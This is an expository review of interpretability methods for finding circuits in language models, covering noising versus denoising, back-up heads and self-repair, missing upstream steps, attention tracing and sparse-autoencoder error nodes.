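Noising finds every input to the AND and ADDER gates, while denoising finds every input to the OR and ADDER gates. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they miss inputs to OR gates.

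Methods differ in how they treat an OR gate under noising. Attribution patching finds neither input, because it scores each one with the other intact. A greedy search permanently discards the first input it tests, because removing it changes nothing, and then keeps the other, which has become essential. The search order therefore determines which input is kept. A learned mask (a set of trainable on-off switches) also keeps one input, and which one depends on the switches' starting values.

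Suppose the output is ($A_1$ AND $A_2$) plus ($A_3$ OR $A_4$), and each gate contributes 1. A small, faithful circuit needs only one of the OR gate's inputs, $A_3$ or $A_4$.

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_4$ | 1 | 0 |
| all four | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit is perfectly faithful, so adding $A_4$ would make it larger without improving its faithfulness. The second passes the complement test but lacks half of the AND gate. Only the circuit with all four inputs does well on both tests.

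### Combining noising and denoising

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose applying both interventions and combining the results. For attribution patching, they add a score computed with gradients from the clean run to one computed with gradients from the corrupted run. For learned masks, they train one mask for each intervention and average the two.

Experiments on GPT-2 small treated attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and covered three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged the model more than removing a circuit with the same number of edges found with noising alone. The difference was largest for attribution patching, as expected if that method misses both branches of an OR gate.

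The combined method's circuits also varied less from run to run. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and, for each pair, counted the edges that appeared in only one of the two circuits. The table shows how much lower this count was, on average, for the combined method on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names.

| Edges in the circuit | Greedy search | Attribution patching | Learned mask |
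|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Swapping one edge for another adds two to the count, so the reduction of 89.6 corresponds to about 45 fewer swapped edges in a circuit of 1,000. The paper doesn't give the original counts, so we can't tell from these reductions how much variation remains.

Comparing the two interventions also labels each edge by gate type. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and the rest belong to ADDER gates. In the name task, the OR edges into a head nearly always came from heads with the same function, while AND edges came from heads with different functions. Removing one OR edge had little effect on the output. But the noising and denoising circuits must be about equal in size, or some ADDER edges get the wrong label.

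The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with attribution patching, where they were more faithful. Chen, Yang and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage and describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

The combination can also miss redundant latents behind another gate. In the invented gate model from the section on testing, the metric is $4 \times G \times \max(A, B)$, so A and B can replace each other only while G is working. Noising A changes nothing because B still has its clean value, and denoising A changes nothing because G still has its corrupted value of 0. The same is true of B, so attribution patching would find only G, whichever interventions it combines. The theory excludes this case by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output.

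### Back-up heads

The clearest evidence that language models contain back-ups comes from GPT-2 small on the name task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three attention heads that mainly copy the right name to the output. The difference between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight back-up heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight heads at their original outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, so the back-ups partly compensate for the ablated heads.

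Gong and colleagues also prove that scores computed on the intact model can't always find such heads. A perfectly dormant back-up and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect of zero. Their remedy is to ablate a known set of main units $S$ and measure how much each other unit's effect grows:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present}).$$

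Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output from ablating $u$. In the example with $\min(1, a + b)$, ablating the second latent has no effect while the first is present, but changes $y$ by 1 once the first has been ablated. Ablating an irrelevant latent has no effect whether or not the first is present.

This score ranked a random back-up head above a random other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for GradDrop, the best score from the intact model, and 50 percent for chance. Ablating other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, identified the back-ups no better than chance. The growth therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

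Gong and colleagues then added the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without back-ups. This reduced the gap between how the circuit and the full model responded to ablating the three main heads from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the ablation instead reduced the gap to 0.18, although that method was worse at identifying the known back-ups. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

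The method needs a starting set of main units, and its success on this task may not carry over to others. In 12 further tests on GPT-2 small, covering four mechanisms, the growth score's rank correlation with the measured repair averaged only 0.12.

### Back-ups or counterweights

A unit that seems to take over after an ablation may have been working against the ablated unit all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains apparent self-repair in general. Instead of ablating a unit, they vary its signal gradually. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the signal as it is, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal from a prompt with the opposite answer. They find that the contribution of a later unit $r$ follows a straight line:

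$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, they call the unit a counterweight. Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. The unit's contribution is $1 - 1 = 0$ in the intact model and 1 when the signal is removed. An ablation would make this unit look like a dormant back-up that had just switched on, although it responds to the signal in the same way throughout.

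They tested this on judging statements true or false, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because they chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. In the name task in GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten attention heads. Seven of them followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

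The distinction matters for selection because many counterweights have a clearly negative effect in the intact model. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B changed the metric by −2.1 at full signal and by +3.9 when the signal was reversed strongly enough. A filter that ignores the sign of a score can select such units without a search for back-ups. It would miss only the counterweights whose two terms cancel in the intact model.

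Self-repair also involves units smaller than heads. Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that a few neurons could often account for most of the self-repair in an MLP layer. Many other neurons also changed slightly, with effects that partly cancelled. If latents behave similarly, a circuit that adds only the few latents with large changes would still miss the combined effect of the many that change slightly.

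### What is known about latents

None of these studies tested SAE latents. But a back-up latent that is inactive on both prompts would score zero under the usual methods, as does any latent with the same activation on both. In the Gemma 2 2B experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, more than 90 percent of the latents scored zero on a typical prompt. Most of these are probably irrelevant, but they would include any such back-ups.

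Latents in the same SAE can't switch on in response to each other's ablation, because the encoder computes them all from one activation vector before the ablation takes place. A latent that compensates by switching on must therefore be in a later layer. Two latents in the same SAE can be redundant only if both are already active.

A latent that switches on in a later layer isn't necessarily a back-up either, because the SAE error may already have contained much of what the latent represents, as in Li's test on subject-verb agreement.

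Applying the growth score to latents would be a better test. This would mean ablating the selected latents, recomputing the later layers, and scoring every later latent again. Ablating each latent separately would take too many runs, but Gong and colleagues also tried a gradient-based version, which did almost as well on the back-up heads (0.938 compared with 0.941).

### Back-up latents in the "starts with E" experiment

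In the "starts with E" experiment, neither main latent ranked first on some prompts. *How Do SAE Circuits Fail?*, which reports the experiment, suggests that one explanation is back-up latents, which might promote " E" precisely when the main pair does not. The experimenters didn't test this.

All the latents in the experiment belong to one SAE at layer 5, so none of them can switch on because the main pair failed. At most, they could be active on different words from those that activate the main pair. Different latents would then contribute on different prompts, which averaging hides, but they would not be redundant on any one prompt.

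The scores also make redundancy a poor explanation for these failures. If the leading latent were redundant with an active main latent, as in $\min(1, a + b)$, both would have a first-order score of about zero. Instead, the leading latent has the highest score on its prompt, and a circuit for that prompt alone would include it. Redundancy could still hide other latents that do not rank first on any prompt.

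The experimenters propose looking for absorbing latents whose encoder directions are nearly perpendicular to those of the main pair, because latents with similar encoders would tend to be active together. But most pairs of directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this would hardly narrow the search. Perpendicular encoders also let two latents be active independently, whereas making one active when the other is off would need encoders with a negative similarity. In the absorption example, the encoders of the general and specific latents had a similarity of −0.71 at full absorption.

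### Choosing latents together

Scoring latents individually can also split up groups that only work together. Suppose a model has two pathways, each of which needs both an early and a late latent. In the first pathway, the early latent scores 0.12 and the late one 0.08. In the second, the early latent scores 0.08 and the late one 0.12. A threshold of 0.1 keeps only the early latent from the first pathway and the late latent from the second, so neither pathway works.

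A learned mask avoids this by choosing all the latents at once. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* gives each latent at each token position a switch between 0 (replaced by its average) and 1 (kept). Training adjusts the switches so that the circuit's logit difference matches the full model's, while a penalty favours small circuits. The switches gradually move toward 0 or 1. The researchers used only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream, and left out the error nodes.

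One of their circuits had a faithfulness of 95 percent with fewer than 20 latents. On every task they tried, the masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients for the same number of latents. The difference was small for subject-verb agreement, but on a task that involved looking up names in a Python dictionary, circuits chosen by integrated gradients never got much above half of the model's performance. Some of this advantage is to be expected, since the masks, unlike the integrated gradients scores, were trained for faithfulness. That training also brings back the risk of creating a circuit that works differently from the model.

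The dictionary circuit did help the researchers find a real weakness. It suggested that the model checks whether a name is a key by detecting repeated words, so they wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value but not a key. Looking it up should produce an error, but the model gave a digit a probability of 66 percent and the start of an error message only 8 percent.

The masks had no clear advantage in completeness. For subject-verb agreement, the researchers ablated five random subsets of 14 latents from a 55-latent circuit, and the circuit and the full model mostly responded alike. Ablating all 55 latents removed the model's preference for the correct verb form. But when the researchers compared circuits of many sizes, integrated gradients sometimes had slightly better complement scores than masks.

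They also trained ten masks with different penalties and found that the latents in the smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in the larger ones. The selection is therefore stable when the penalty changes, but this doesn't show that training a mask from different starting values would select the same latents. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the selected edges varied with the starting values.

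### A loose filter before the mask

Training a mask takes far more computation than attribution patching, so Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) use both in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They first remove the edges with the lowest attribution scores, using a deliberately loose threshold, and then train a mask on the rest. They tested this on the name task in GPT-2 small, with circuits that left out about 94 percent of the edges.

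| Method | Difference between the names' logits | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.13 | 4 |
| Learned mask | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Both | 3.42 | 1,579 |

The hybrid took 46 percent less time than the mask alone and was nearly as good. It also kept four S-inhibition heads, which stop the name-copying heads from choosing the repeated name. These heads matter through their effect on other heads, and attribution patching alone dropped some of them when used to find such a small circuit.

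A loose filter helps keep cooperating units with low scores, but not units with scores of zero. Both inputs of a perfect OR gate score zero, so any threshold above zero would remove them before the mask could keep one. Gu and colleagues tested one task on one small model, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and had not yet tuned the threshold. It is therefore unclear how loose the filter would have to be for latents.

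### Why small masks drop redundant latents

The penalty that keeps a mask small also favours dropping redundant latents. Other mask methods have similar penalties. For example, the two that *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses for comparison penalise either the sum of the mask values or the number of units kept. In outline, the training loss is the circuit's distance from the full model's metric plus a cost $\lambda$ for each latent kept. For the pair in $\min(1, a + b)$, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the choices are:

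| Latents kept | Distance from the model | Size penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| one | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When two latents are redundant, keeping one always gives a lower loss than keeping both, however small the penalty. A reader of the Gemma 9B report compared this to lasso regression, a statistical method with a similar penalty, which tends to keep one variable from a related group. The reader pointed out that lasso can also miss variables that matter only in combination. In regression, statisticians usually address this by adding a penalty on squared coefficients, which spreads weight across the group, but this would work against the aim of keeping the circuit small.

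A different remedy is to penalise the performance that remains after removing the circuit. With a penalty of $\mu$ per unit of $y$, the loss is $\lambda + \mu$ for keeping one latent and $2\lambda$ for keeping both, so keeping both gives a lower loss whenever $\mu$ is larger than $\lambda$. For example, with $\mu = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.4 for one latent and 0.2 for both. The resulting circuit is larger and no more faithful, but it includes both latents that can produce the effect. The denoising mask of Chen, Yang and colleagues works on the same principle, because it gives the circuit's edges their corrupted values and leaves all the others clean.

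## Missing upstream steps and attention

A circuit can contain the right latent but omit the earlier latents that activate it. The usual filter keeps a latent only if ablating it changes the model's final output. An earlier latent can be essential for activating a later one and still have little effect on the output. The filter then keeps the later latent and drops the earlier one.

### Effects that don't carry through a chain

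Mueller traces this problem, like overdetermination, to the counterfactual theory of causation. Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, meaning that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so the survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

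The same can happen with latents. Suppose latent A activates a later latent B, which raises the metric by 2, and that A also lowers the metric by 2 through a separate route.

| Ablated | Activation of A | Activation of B | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 |

B has an effect of −2, and A, the latent that activates B, has an effect of exactly 0. The circuit would therefore include B and leave out A even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

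A threshold can also exclude upstream latents whose effects don't cancel. If B has an effect of 0.6 and ten earlier latents each supply a tenth of its activation, each of the ten has an effect of about 0.06, so a threshold of 0.1 keeps B and excludes all ten. A faithfulness test can detect this omission if it recomputes B's activation during the ablated run, because ablating all ten together turns B off. The same test would miss the omission of A in the table, since ablating A leaves the metric at 4.

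### When dependence is transitive

Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which the dependence does carry through. Let A have two possible values $a_1$ and $a_2$, and likewise for B and C. C depends on A if

$$A = a_1 \Rightarrow B = b_1, \qquad B = b_1 \Rightarrow C = c_1,$$

$$A = a_2 \Rightarrow B = b_2, \qquad (A = a_2 \text{ and } B = b_2) \Rightarrow C = c_2,$$

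and $c_1 \neq c_2$. A billiards shot meets these conditions. If the player hits ball A, it hits ball B, which sinks ball C. If the player doesn't, B stays still and C stays on the table. The hiker's case fails the last condition, because the hiker survives with or without the boulder.

It is also enough that each possible value of B results from some value of A and that every causal path from A to C passes through B. The boulder example doesn't meet these conditions either, because the boulder can kill the hiker directly as well as make the hiker duck.

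Mueller argues that neural networks will rarely meet either set of conditions. Many neurons influence B, so one value of A is unlikely to determine B's value alone. A can also affect C through many paths that bypass B. If one layer of $n$ neurons lies between A and C, there are $n$ paths between them, and the number grows exponentially as layers are added. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck that all the information must pass through, but it is too coarse a unit to interpret. Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks among neurons, attention heads or latents.

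A chain that doesn't meet the conditions for guaranteed transitivity may still transmit most of an effect. Researchers have to measure the effect of A on C because they can't infer it from the two edges. Mueller recommends reading each edge as a local relationship by default. The edges that Marks and colleagues compute are an exception, because their scores already include the downstream node's effect on the metric.

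### The succession latent with no inputs

Mueller found missing steps in one of the circuits that Marks and colleagues published for Pythia-70M. The model continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues attributed this to two mechanisms, one that copies earlier elements of a list (induction) and one that promotes the next item in a sequence (succession). The succession mechanism appeared at latent 14579 in the layer 3 attention output. This latent had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't show how the model recognised a sequence.

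Mueller reran the method with the activation of latent 14579 as the metric, in place of the difference between two next-token logits. Earlier latents then scored highly if they changed this activation, whatever their effect on the output. The new circuit contained latents and edges missing from the original one, and Mueller labelled them by hand. They include two chains:

| Layer | Numbers | Commas |
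|---|---|---|
| 0 | specific numbers | all commas |
| 1 | sequences of numbers in any order | commas within lists of numbers |
| 2 | increasing sequences of numbers | commas and elements of comma-separated number lists |

These chains feed induction latents that are active only in particular contexts, and those latents feed the succession latent. The new circuit supports the label "succession" but also narrows it in a way the original circuit couldn't have, since the latent's inputs suggest that it responds mainly to numbers and not to ordered lists in general.

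The case study doesn't establish that non-transitivity caused the omission. The node threshold for number sequences was four times the one for the 86-node agreement circuit, so it may have excluded the number latents because their effects on the output were modest. Ablating all the increasing-sequence latents together would help distinguish these explanations. If this turned off latent 14579 and the preference for "4" fell sharply, the threshold was probably too high, whereas if the preference barely changed, something else was compensating for the latent's loss.

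### How many steps to keep

Dropping the requirement that latents affect the output can let too many into the circuit. If every latent has ten important inputs, tracing one latent back three steps can bring in $10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}110$ others. Mueller's circuit for the succession latent, 14579, also included latents that are active inside citations of the form "[@12]". These influence the succession latent on the prompts used, but probably only because many of those prompts contained such citations.

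Mueller's answer depends on what the circuit is for. For editing or pruning a model, it may be enough to keep the latents that affect the output. For predicting how the model will behave on new inputs, some purely local steps are also necessary, and researchers should favour those that most shorten the description of the algorithm. The number-list latents meet that standard, unlike the citation latents.

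He also recommends finding circuits on more diverse prompts and testing them on prompts that differ in controlled ways. Averaging over more diverse prompts would push the citation latents below the threshold, because they would matter on a smaller share of the data. It would also remove rare latents that do matter.

A compromise is to rerun the attribution only for selected latents that lack an adequate explanation, as Mueller did for one latent. Each rerun needs new thresholds, because a change of 0.1 in a latent's activation isn't comparable to a change of 0.1 in a logit difference. Attribution graphs partly avoid the problem because they score influence with the absolute values of the edges. In the table with latents A and B, A's two routes to the output would add up instead of cancelling.

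### Circuits from a few residual-stream SAEs

The circuits in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* use only four residual-stream SAEs, so they omit intermediate steps by design. Everything a later layer uses must pass through the residual stream, so each SAE captures all the information that later layers could use, apart from the SAE error. Using so few SAEs makes the method practical for large models. Marks and colleagues used three per layer, which would mean 240 SAEs for a model with 80 layers.

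The resulting circuits show which information the model needs at four depths, but not how or where the model computes it. In the Python dictionary task, for example, some attention heads or MLPs must have compared words to detect the repeated ones, but the circuit includes none of them.

These circuits also contain latents that don't correspond to any step in the computation. If the model computes something early and uses it only at the end, the circuit needs a latent for it in every SAE in between. The researchers chose the task with two names as a stress test because it depends on attention heads moving names between tokens. Each name needed a latent at every SAE, even where the intermediate layers did nothing to it. With 50 names and four SAEs, carrying the names forward would take at least 200 latents. The circuit can therefore be large and still lack the mechanism that selects the right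 name.

### Attention patterns held fixed

An attention head's queries and keys determine how much it attends to each earlier token, and its values determine what it copies from those tokens. Because attribution graphs hold the attention weights fixed, they can trace what a head copied from a token but not why it attended to that token.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) illustrates the gap with an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from latents on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". In effect, the explanation is that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

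Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the earlier "Sally", and copying from that token at full weight would add 5 to the logit of "Sally". The edge is then $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. Suppose also that a latent on the final "Aunt" makes the head attend to the earlier "Sally". In the real model, ablating this latent would lower the weight to 0.1 and the head's contribution to 0.5, a drop of 4.0. But if the weight is fixed at 0.9, the latent has no edge through this head.

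An SAE circuit scored with ordinary gradients could still include this latent, because the gradient also passes through the attention weights. But the edge wouldn't show whether the latent changed where the head attended or what it copied.

Kamath and colleagues say the missing information makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts. Hanna and colleagues give a similar warning about the graphs their library produces. But fixed attention is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generation model, treats attention weights as constants and leaves explaining them to future work.

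### Tracing a head's attention to latents

Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is a product of the two tokens' residual-stream vectors with a learned matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. Kamath and colleagues replace each vector with its SAE decomposition and multiply out:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,\big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \dots$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of a latent at the attending token (the query side), and $a_j$ is the activation of a latent at the token being attended to (the key side). The omitted terms involve the bias or the SAE error. Each term in the sum is one pair of latents' contribution to the score. For example, if the query latent has an activation of 2, the key latent has an activation of 3 and their directions interact with a strength of 0.5, the pair adds 3. With 100 active latents on each side, one head has 10,000 such pairs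 for each pair of tokens, so researchers look only at the largest contributions.

They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. With 16 heads in each of three layers, and the option of skipping any layer, there are about $17^3 = 4{,}913$ routes between two latents. Kamath and colleagues avoid having so many routes by using an SAE in the residual stream at every layer and computing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each route then passes through at most one head, so an edge's value can be split into contributions from each head. However, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the edges there may hold only for one prompt.

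In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads combine a rule for attending to names in general with a more specific rule for attending to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by linking first names to the titles before them. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the name of an aunt or uncle on the key side of the heads that attend to these names, the model stopped copying "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names.

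Getting this effect required intervening on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. Holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed cut the number needed by more than half. This suggests that other heads normally start attending to "Sally" when the main ones stop, which would be another instance of self-repair.

A graph that treats attention as fixed can completely hide a mechanism. For example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the graphs for both prompts, the latents that lead to the answer get strong input from "banana" latents and general noun latents. These inputs differ somewhat between the prompts, but the differences don't explain the opposite answers.

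Different attention heads carry the information depending on whether the colour fits "banana". Concordance heads, as Kamath and colleagues call them, attend from the colour to "banana" when it fits, and discordance heads do so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the query-side input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

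### Competition between tokens

A token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, because the softmax normalizes across all of them. If one token scores 5 and the only alternative scores 1, the first gets a weight of 0.98. If the alternative also scores 5, the weight is 0.5. Explaining only the score of 5 would therefore miss a latent whose effect is to lower the alternative's score. Kamath and colleagues can find such latents by inspecting the scores at other tokens, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

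ACC++, the method that Franco and colleagues used to compare circuits for different name orders, works directly with the attention weight. It splits the residual stream at a token into the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, then splits each output along the directions that the head's $W_{QK}$ matrix is sensitive to. Each pair of component and direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the signals by integrated gradients and removes them one at a time, recomputing the softmax, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges, and the search continues from the components that wrote them.

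Its predecessor, from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), approximated the softmax with a linear function. For the task with two names in Gemma 2 2B, the newer method reduced the average circuit from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. Franco and colleagues regard most of the dropped components as spurious, because the circuit still meets their test for each attention weight without them.

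But that test can leave out necessary signals. Suppose a head needs two signals to attend to a name. Removing one brings the attention weight below the threshold, so the search stops before adding the other to the circuit. The smaller circuits may therefore omit parts of the mechanism as well as noise.

ACC++ does not need SAEs, and its nodes are whole heads and MLPs. Franco and colleagues count a signal as interpretable if a judge accepts its machine-written description reliably more often for contexts where the signal is strongest than for random contexts. By this lenient standard, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also uses no SAEs. It finds small subspaces of queries and keys that correspond to a human-readable property, such as a word's semantic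 category.

### Simplifying or replacing attention

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the method. They train it further with a penalty on the number of tokens each head attends to, while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22 percent of its possible attention connections, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44 percent. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo.

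Circuits in the sparser models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. Having so few active connections also makes it practical to identify which heads produce an edge between two transcoder latents. However, the circuits describe the retrained model. Its loss is similar to the original model's, but that doesn't show that both attend to the same tokens for the same reasons, so a step missing from the new circuit could still matter in the original.

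*Low-rank sparse attention* (Lorsa) is a replacement for attention layers that leaves the original model unchanged. It splits attention into many sparsely active units, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction, including the attention step. The model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

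Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since applied the approach to Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention unit, these graphs list the query and key latents that contribute most to where it attends. Like transcoders, the units only approximate the original layers, so researchers still need to confirm the steps by intervening on the model itself.

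### A trace that ends in error nodes

Explaining the attention can still leave an earlier step unexplained. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The original graph linked "B" latents on that option directly to the answer "B". In their new analysis, the researchers found that the relevant heads attend to tokens where "correct answer" latents are active, and they supported this by moving the activity of those latents to other options.

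They then tried to find what had activated the "correct answer" latents. Part of the input came from latents for 1945 as the end of the war and part from latents on the question's words. They couldn't trace the mechanism further because SAE error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

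## What the autoencoder does not reconstruct

Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku until they reached SAE error nodes, where the trace ended. A lower threshold or more accurate scores wouldn't have extended it, because a selection rule can only include latents that exist. Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in the SAE error, which the circuit either includes as an unexplained vector or omits.

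### A small error with a large effect

Adding the SAE error to the reconstruction restores the model's exact activation, however bad the SAE is. But the error node is a single unlabeled vector, so it also hides what the SAE missed.

Suppose an activation has two perpendicular parts. One represents the topic of the text and has a variance of 96. The other represents grammatical number. It is +2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones, so its variance is 4 if both are equally common. An SAE reconstructs the topic part perfectly but has no latent for number, so it explains 96 percent of the variance. To choose the verb, later layers multiply the number part by 1.5, which gives the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The correct verb's logit is therefore 3 higher on every prompt. The table shows what happens when every node outside the circuit takes its average value.

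| Nodes kept | Number part | Lead of the right verb | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents and the error node | +2 or −2 | 3 | 1 |
| All latents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The error node | +2 or −2 | 3 | 1 |

The error contains 4 percent of the variance but all the information the task needs. Between "The teacher" and "The teachers", the error changes by 4 along the number direction, so its first-order attribution score is $1.5 \times 4 = 6$. A change ten times as large would score zero if later layers ignored its direction.

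An error node has one score for everything in it, so opposing effects can cancel. If this error also contained a second missed signal that changed the metric by −5.95, the node would score 0.05, and a threshold of 0.1 would exclude both signals.

Parts of a real SAE's error can also have opposite effects on the model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) studies an SAE whose reconstructions gave better next-token predictions than the original activations. The paper splits the error into a part aligned with the prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the aligned part back to the reconstruction lowered the cross-entropy loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) by 0.111, while adding the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33. Most SAE reconstructions make predictions worse, so these sizes may not be typical.

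### How much variance is missing

In the Pythia-70M SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the reconstruction error accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that the error in Gemma 2 2B was 6 percent of the variance at layer 0 and 53 percent at layer 22, measured on the prompts of its six tasks using SAEs with about 100 active latents per token. The two sets of figures come from different models, SAEs and texts, so they don't show that larger models are harder to reconstruct.

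The Gemma study never ablated the errors, so it doesn't measure how much the tasks depend on them. It computed each error on the clean prompt and held it fixed while ablating latents. This can make the latents look less important than they are.

Suppose the SAE at every layer captures half of the signal for a name and leaves the other half in the error. Ablating the latents at layer 10 reduces the signal from 1 to 0.5. At layer 11, the SAE captures 0.25 of the incoming 0.5, and the fixed error adds its original 0.5, so the signal rises to 0.75. It reaches 0.875 at layer 12 and 0.94 at layer 13, although the model did nothing to restore the signal.

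The fixed errors could have preserved some information about the names, which may partly explain why ablating the shared latents didn't reduce accuracy on sentences with two names. If so, that information wasn't enough to keep the answer correct when the study ablated each prompt's own highest-scoring latents.

### Why variance is a poor guide

SAEs are trained to reduce squared error, which depends on how much a direction varies, not on how later layers use it. Shi and colleagues describe two cases where a direction's variance did not match its effect on the model.

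In a 2026 report, Gurnee and colleagues split a model's vector for a concept into a component built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive, and a remainder. The first component had a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They then swapped components between two concepts in a task about generating members of a category. Swapping the small component put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. This shows that a component with little of the variance can have most of the effect on the output. The report is self-published, uses proprietary models and has no known replication, and the researchers didn't test whether an SAE reconstructs the small component.

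An SAE can also devote latents to a direction that has little effect on the model's output. At one site in a model, Braun and colleagues found in 2024 that the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token position. An ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to this direction, while an SAE trained end to end, meaning trained to preserve the model's output, devoted two. End-to-end training may therefore free latents for directions that matter.

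*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B on copying, subject-verb agreement and the task with two names. The study combined the effects of changing individual latents to predict the effect of changing several together. How often these predictions had the wrong sign was almost uncorrelated with an SAE's unexplained variance (−0.11 to −0.01), but had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with a measure of how much of the joint effect the individual effects left unexplained. These results concern latents the SAEs have, so they don't show what was missing, but they are a reason not to choose an SAE for circuit work by reconstruction error alone.

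### What happens without error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested their agreement circuits with different sets of error nodes removed. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted Pythia-70M and limited how faithful a circuit could be, no matter how many latents it contained. Removing the attention and MLP errors was less disruptive.

The difference makes sense because an attention or MLP output is only one addition to the residual stream, while the stream carries everything that later layers use. Losses in the stream also accumulate. If each residual-stream SAE preserved 90 percent of a signal and no later layer restored it, six SAEs in a row would leave 53 percent ($0.9^6$), and twenty-six would leave 6 percent.

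The disruption doesn't prove that the errors contain information specific to agreement. Deleting them may also remove what the model needs for any text, or push it into an unusual state. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. In later studies, that difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation toward another. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other changes in directions the model normally uses.

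### The dispute over error nodes

Marks and colleagues keep error nodes in their circuits to separate the effects they can interpret from those they can't yet explain. Without these nodes, the graph would describe a degraded version of the model, missing whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

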